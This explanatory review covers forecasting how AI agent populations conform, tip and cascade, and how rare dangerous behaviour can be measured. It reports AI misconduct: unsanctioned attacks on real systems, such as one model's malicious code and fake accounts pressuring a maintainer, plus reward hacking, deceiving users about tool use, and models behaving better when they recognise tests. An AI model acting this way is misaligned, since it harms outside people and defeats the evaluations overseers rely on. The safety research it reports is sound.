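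For most models, β fell as groups grew. A group needs a β of about half the natural logarithm of its size to reach unanimity, so each model had a group size beyond which its agents almost never reached unanimity. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* reports that models counted long lists about as well as short ones, and links the decline to the social setting of the task. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes the limit as perceptual. Agents followed a majority of 75 to 25 at every group size, but responded less reliably to a slight majority as the list grew. The two explanations may be compatible, because a model that can count a list when asked to may not count it when asked for an opinion.

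The decline with size isn't universal. In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, three models showed a stable or slightly rising majority force in groups of 20 to 500. That study covered nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, and added a term for bias:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

A positive h means that the model leans towards the first opinion. If the bias is weak enough compared with the majority force, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members would otherwise reject. This requires β to be above 1 and the size of h to be below

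√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At this limit the response curve just touches the diagonal, as it does at Granovetter's tipping point. The limit is 0.17 when β is 1.6 and 0.22 when β is 1.8. For a model with a bias of 0.2, estimating β as 1.8 when it is really 1.6 could therefore lead to a forecast that the group will stay stuck when it will in fact recover.

More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for the model Gemma 3 27B. For one of these pairs, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back when the stubborn agents left. On the choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Across models and opinions, the numbers of stubborn agents needed to tip a group were clustered around the values calculated from β and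 h, with individual cases scattered above and below them.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention?

Stubborn agents also appear in experiments on conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play the naming game, in which two randomly paired agents each pick a name and score points if the names match. Each agent sees the results of its last few encounters and doesn't know that it belongs to a population. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a common name.

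The researchers then added committed agents, which always used a different name. The share of committed agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 70B to 67 per cent for Llama 2 70B, depending on which name the group already used. In a comparable experiment with people, the figure was about 25 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is imprecise because it represents a single agent in a group of 48. Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned their weaker name without any committed agents, so there was no stable convention to overturn.

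In these experiments any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) restricted which agents could meet. It used measured responses from four models instead of live queries, which made it possible to simulate up to 100,000 agents. The table gives the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention in networks of 10,000.

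| Position of the committed agents | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Chosen at random | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

For most models, a convention was easier to overturn on a network than in a population where everyone could meet. With Phi-4, randomly placed dissenting agents had to make up 29 per cent of a fully mixed population to displace the convention the model was biased towards, but only 13 per cent of a sparse network where everyone had four contacts. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share needed rose from 24 per cent in the mixed population to 31 per cent on the network. A safety test in a fully mixed group could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share needed on a network.

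Baumann and Starnini point out that this approach assumes an agent's response doesn't depend on its place in the network. The assumption is reasonable for the naming game, where an agent sees only its own recent encounters, but it would be wrong for their social media users, who know how many accounts they follow.

### Can tests on single agents reveal what a group will do?

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude from an experiment in which agents chose between two names, Q and M, that a group's bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. Llama 3.1 70B agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50 per cent, but groups of them came to favour M.

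The bias appeared by an agent's third encounter. Agents that had played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. Agents that had played Q and then M, and failed both times, chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time. A test of first choices could not have detected this difference, because it arises only after two failures.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic result in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They measured a single agent's choice after every possible history, and simulations based on those measurements closely matched groups of live models. Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between two words, the favoured word won 63 per cent of the time in the smallest populations shown and every time in the largest. For some models and words, two agents were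 enough to make the outcome certain, while for others it took about 10,000.

The two findings concern different tests. An agent's first choice, made with no history, can be a poor predictor of the group's choice. For some pairs of words, the group settled on the one that single agents had initially favoured less. But the same agent's responses to every situation it might meet in the group are enough to predict the outcome, at least when the agents are copies of one model and the researcher knows who meets whom. This is consistent with Vaid's argument that isolated evaluations miss socially driven misconduct, since a planted record is enough to bring out the misconduct in an agent that is otherwise alone.

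Predicting what a group of agents will settle on requires knowing who meets whom, even if the agents' measured responses are exact. Passaro and colleagues found that GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" in large populations where any agent could meet any other. With the same responses, agents in a network of 100,000 with four contacts each always settled on "he".

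The number of situations to measure can also become unmanageable. With two names and a memory of five encounters, an agent has 1,365 possible histories, including the shorter ones before its fifth encounter. With ten names, it has more than ten billion. Agents with personalities, long conversations and access to one another's arguments would have far more. Baumann and Starnini propose adding such details to the measured response one at a time until predicted and simulated behaviour agree.

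Another option is to learn the responses from groups that are already interacting. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fits a model from statistical physics, in which agents update their opinions to reduce social pressure from their contacts. The fitted model accurately predicted collective behaviour on questions and types of network that were not used to fit it. This approach avoids testing every situation separately, but it requires letting groups interact first, which is a drawback if the behaviour in question is dangerous. The fit also showed something that counting would not show, which is that on questions with a correct answer, agents that held it influenced the others more than agents that were wrong.

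## How accurately could dangerous AI dispositions be measured?

Resharing a post and cheating on a faulty test are easy to provoke and count. Safety researchers worry more about behaviour that is rare, or that a model might not show during a test, such as joining other AI systems in defying instructions. They would still need to measure a response function, but its probabilities may be thousands of times smaller than those Baumann and Starnini measured with 200 queries per condition. Repeating the question also does not reduce some of the errors.

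### What can a clean test result rule out?

If a model's true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance that it behaves well in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Vaid saw no cheating by Claude Opus 5.5 in 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view, which gives an upper limit of 3.5 per cent. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found no confirmed sabotage of research by four leading models (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). How reassuring that is depends on the number of trials, because 300 clean trials give an upper limit of 1 per cent and 3,000 give 0.1 per cent.

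Whether such a limit is low enough depends on how many agents see each act. Suppose 1,000 agents see each act of defiance, and each copies it with probability p. One act leads directly to 1,000p more on average, so the tipping point is p = 0.001. Below that rate, a single act leads to an average of 1/(1 − 1,000p) acts in total, including itself, which is the amplification factor again. At a rate of 0.0009 the total is ten. At 0.0011 most chains still die out, but about 18 per cent keep growing until few agents are left to join.

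Telling a rate of 0.0009 from one of 0.001 takes about 384,000 queries. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and 1.96 standard errors must shrink to 0.0001, so n must be about 1.96² × 0.001/0.0001². Even with that many queries, a model with a true rate of 0.0009 would pass the test only half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80 per cent takes about 760,000 queries.

| True copying rate | Average total from one act | Queries needed to show that the rate is below 0.001 |
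|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 10 | 384,000 |
| 0.0008 | 5 | 96,000 |
| 0.0005 | 2 | 15,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.1 | 3,000, if none shows copying |

A model with a copying rate of 0.0001 has a 74 per cent chance of answering 3,000 queries without copying once. Fewer queries are needed when fewer agents see each act. If ten agents see each act, the tipping point is a copying rate of 10 per cent, and about 3,500 queries are enough to distinguish that from 9 per cent.

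More queries reduce this kind of error, but only queries that give the model an opportunity to misbehave should count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests, or one in 120 million. An earlier search covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The three rates cover different models and degrees of misconduct,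 but much of the difference between them probably comes from how often the models had the chance to misbehave.

An accurate estimate also depends on recognising the misconduct. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a model with a true rate of 0.0001 will appear to have a rate of 0.0011, on the wrong side of the tipping point. Checking the flagged responses by hand can correct these errors, but it won't find misconduct that the judge missed. Anthropic's earlier search overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, including the fourth incident.

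### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers cannot test a model on the billions of queries it will receive after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed extrapolating from a smaller set of test queries. For each test query, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few largest. They found that the negative logarithm of the largest probability tends to follow a power law in the number of queries, shrinking by about the same factor with every tenfold increase.

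Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ probability of triggering the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000. A test that ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have shown the behaviour, but the full deployment of 100,000 queries is forecast to include one that triggers it one time in ten.

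Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, it was that close 72 per cent of the time. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking, self-preservation or copying itself elsewhere in multiple-choice questions, under thousands of different standing instructions. The forecast of the highest probability was wrong by 5 percentage points on average. On questions where no instruction in the test sample had made the bad choice the more likely one, it was wrong by 14 points.

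These forecasts could help find instigators. Among a million agents, the first to defy its instructions may be the one with the most provocative prompt, and the method estimates how provocative the worst prompt will be. A copying rate is harder to forecast this way because it is an average over everyone who sees the act. A tenfold error would also hide the difference between a rate of 0.0001 and the tipping point. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and later queries come from the same source, and they extrapolated by no more than a factor of 1,000.

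In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of queries by changing a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, so that it misbehaved more often. To correct for the change, they weighted each response by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. A response with a probability of 0.1 in the altered model and 0.0001 in the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a response. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer queries. If the same reduction held for the copying example, 384,000 queries would become 19,000 to 38,000. But they tested small models on single questions, not agents on long tasks, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

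Neither study compared its forecasts with what happened after a real release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) made that comparison in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use, they used the rate in these replies as the forecast of the rate after release.

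Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates that followed. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21: it predicted 1.7 cases of a form of reward hacking per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. This error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, so a bigger sample would not have prevented it. Williams and colleagues calculate that without these differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also found that the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better where rates had changed by half or more, which is where a forecast is most useful.

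### Does a model behave the same way outside the test?

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those. If its real copying rate is 0.005, the measured rate will be 0.0005. The forecaster will conclude that defiance can't spread, although the real rate is five times the tipping point. Extra queries will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it, as happened with noisy surveys of human thresholds.

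Several studies in 2025 found that openly available models could recognise tests, and developers have reported that their own models can too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because its output so often mentioned that it was being tested.

Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that it is difficult to identify and discard the tests that a model recognised. They looked for signs of recognition inside six models and in their responses. Internally, all six distinguished test prompts from real conversations at least moderately well, but at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no sign of recognition. The internal score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). Part of the internal difference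 may reflect the style of the prompts, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chat. Either way, the absence of any mention of a test in a transcript is weak evidence that the model took the situation for real.

Asking models about their dispositions is no more reliable. During AISI's tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the incident in a setting where nothing could reach the internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, October 2026). They returned the model to the moment before the attack and edited its summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of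 the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But its behaviour did not change, and it still attacked in every sample with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples, which is consistent with a true rate of about 4 to 30 per cent.

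Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in three models. Kuran's citizens misstate their dispositions because they fear punishment. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a different cause for the models, that training to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they had no access to the training data to check. In either case, a forecaster can't learn an agent's threshold by asking how many others would have to defy instructions before it did.

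Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The improvement may be real, or the newer models may be better at noticing tests.

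The bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have been more careful had it believed they were real. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but this may not indicate restraint, because the main reason it gave in its reasoning was practical obstacles. With fewer obstacles, its rate might not be zero.

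Realistic tests reduce the problem. In Williams and colleagues' resampled conversations, the new models labelled conversations as tests about as rarely as in ordinary use. Resampling works for things people already do with chatbots, but there is no collection of real conversations in which thousands of agents defy their instructions together. Researchers have to invent that scenario to test how a model would respond.

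### Wording, computing conditions and updates

Small changes in wording can change a rare behaviour's probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in eight million attempts, but it gave one to the most effective rewording 28 per cent of the time. Picking the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the usual effect, but a single sentence also made a large difference in Vaid's experiments.

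Researchers can reduce this error by trying more wordings, but not by repeating the same one. Suppose the chance of joining varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. Testing 25 wordings leaves a standard error of two points in the average, even with unlimited queries for each, and testing 400 leaves half a point. Rare behaviour is harder to measure. If one wording in 1,000 always makes the agent act and the others never do, the average rate is 0.001. A researcher who tries 100 wordings 10,000 times each, a million queries in total, still has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the agent act. The wordings should also resemble those the agents will encounter, which a researcher may not know in advance.

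A model can give different answers to the same prompt, even with a fixed random seed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that this order depends partly on how many requests a server is handling at once. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In a test with thousands of completions from OpenAI's service, such divergences occurred at only a few positions in the text.

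Rounding matters less to a forecaster than wording does. A response function already averages over an agent's random choices. Rounding adds a little more randomness of the same kind, and extra queries average it out if the test servers run like the real ones. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that removes this variation, so that repeated runs match exactly. Differences between companies that host the same model are more worrying. One may compress the model or format its prompts differently, so repeating the test at one company won't show how the model behaves at another.

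A new version of a model can invalidate earlier measurements. The attack rate fell by a factor of 200 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, from 60 to 0.3 per cent. It rose across OpenAI's models, from zero with GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that detected the increase before GPT-6 Astra's public release, so a developer can repeat the measurement before releasing a new version. But rates may also change between releases. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, perhaps partly because the company changed the model's standing instructions during deployment.

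### Many copies of one model

A mistake about one person's threshold in a human crowd misplaces only that person in the cumulative threshold distribution F(x). AI agents are often copies of a few models, so their F(x) may consist of a few large steps.

Suppose copies of three models make up 20, 30 and 50 per cent of a population, and their thresholds are 0, 15 and 45 per cent. The first model's copies act unprompted, which brings participation to 20 per cent. That exceeds the second model's threshold, so its copies join and participation reaches 50 per cent. That exceeds the third model's threshold, so everyone acts. If the third threshold is 55 per cent instead of 45, participation stops at 50 per cent, so a ten-point error in estimating that threshold makes the prediction wrong for half the population.

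The margin is five points in both cases. Where the cascade stops at 50 per cent, no agents have thresholds near that level, so the amplification factor is 1 and a small error does no harm. Coarse measurement is enough if the thresholds are not close to a step. The second model's threshold could be anywhere up to 20 and the third's anywhere up to 50 without changing the first forecast. If a model's chance of acting rises around its threshold as gradually as in most of Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, 100 queries near the threshold locate it to within about two points, so 300 queries, 100 for each model, could be enough to forecast the behaviour of millions of agents.

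That much randomness would also change the forecast. If the agents keep reconsidering, some copies of the third model act by chance before participation reaches their threshold, and their example brings in others. The cascade then stops halfway when the third model's threshold is about 66 or higher, instead of just above 50. Confusing a threshold of 45 with one of 55 would no longer change the forecast, but confusing 60 with 70 would. The forecaster therefore needs to know how sharply each model responds around its threshold, as well as the threshold itself.

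Copies of the same model may have different thresholds if they get different instructions, as a sales agent and a medical agent would. This would break one large step in the distribution of thresholds into many small ones. Testing the model under a range of realistic instructions would show how much this happens. More queries can't remove an error common to all the copies. If the third model recognises tests and looks more reluctant than it is, half the population is more willing to act than the forecaster believes, and no other errors offset this one.

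### Readings from inside the model

If a model's answers can mislead, its internal activations might be a better guide. A probe is a simple formula that turns those activations into a score for some property. Vaid trained one on Llama-3.1-8B to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. The scale ran from 0 for agents working alone to 1 for agents told that they could cheat. Agents scored 0.49 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.61) after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47) after seeing the same cheat without a label.

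The intervals are wide and overlap. Even a precise score would measure how closely the agent's internal state resembled permission, not the probability that it cheats. To convert scores into probabilities, a researcher would have to compare them with counts of actual cheating, which would again have sampling error.

Heidari and colleagues' probes face the same difficulty. Given one test prompt and one real conversation, a probe on each model's best layer ranked the two correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probes are therefore useful for detecting that a model represents tests differently from real conversations. But for four of the six models, the probe's strongest correlation with what the model wrote was no higher than that of a random direction in the model's activations.

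Changing a model's activations might improve validity more than reading them. Heidari and colleagues showed that pushing a model towards its internal representation of a test made it mention tests more, by up to 1.5 points on a three-point scale. Pushing it the other way did not consistently reduce these mentions, mainly because they were already rare, and strong pushes made one model return empty answers. Angell and colleagues could correct for their changes because they knew how likely the original model was to give each response. Nobody knows those probabilities for a model that has failed to notice a test, so a researcher who suppresses recognition can't correct the result in the same way.

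Jones and colleagues avoided sampling error by reading the chance of a bad multiple-choice answer directly from the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. A single query can then distinguish 0.0009 from 0.001, rounding aside. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that these probabilities can differ between computing set-ups even when the chosen words stay the same. But the reading is exact only for one prompt and one form of answer. An agent can defy instructions in so many ways over a long task that nobody can add up their probabilities. The exact figure also doesn't help if the model has recognised the question as a test.

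### Can the error be kept below the margin?

For common behaviour, sampling error is manageable. In Granovetter's normal example with a standard deviation of 11, the margin for error is 1.9 percentage points. Baumann and Starnini's 200 queries leave a standard error of up to 3.5 points, which is too large, but 10,000 queries would reduce it to half a point. The sentence that raised Vaid's share of instigators from 6 to 44 per cent had an effect 20 times the margin. Forecasters can avoid that error by reproducing the agents' real prompts, but they won't detect it by repeating a test that uses different ones.

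The best argument for optimism about measuring rare behaviour is that a forecaster seldom needs an exact rate. In the example with 1,000 observers, showing that the copying rate is below 0.001 is enough to rule out a cascade, and a safety factor can allow for bias. If tests might understate the rate by a factor of five, the tested rate has to be below 0.0002, and showing this takes 15,000 queries without any copying.

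| Possible understatement | Basis | Clean queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sampling error only | 3,000 |
| 5 times | Upper end of Williams and colleagues' usual errors | 15,000 |
| 10 times | A model that recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in them | 30,000 |
| 21 times | Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 | 63,000 |
| No limit | A model that recognises every test | No number is enough |

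Developers can run tests of every size in this table. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and importance sampling could reduce the number needed. A model whose rate is far below the tipping point would usually pass, and one result would apply to every copy that runs under similar conditions.

The opposing argument concerns the last row. Williams and colleagues could measure the error in their forecasts because the misbehaviour they studied was common enough to count after release. No such record exists for AI systems that join one another in defiance, so a safety factor of 5 or 21 would be based on behaviour that may have little in common with joint defiance. A model that misbehaves only when it is confident that the situation is real would pass any number of tests that left it unsure. Because its copies share this disposition, they could all be more willing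 to misbehave than the tests indicated.

The optimistic argument is stronger for conduct that models show as readily in tests as elsewhere. Mythos 5, for example, rarely suspected that its alignment was being tested, and it attacked in simulation as it had on the real internet. The pessimistic argument is stronger for dispositions that a model shows only when it believes a situation is real, and it is more relevant now because newer models are more aware of tests. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated. Good conduct deserves much less weight when the model has recognised the test.
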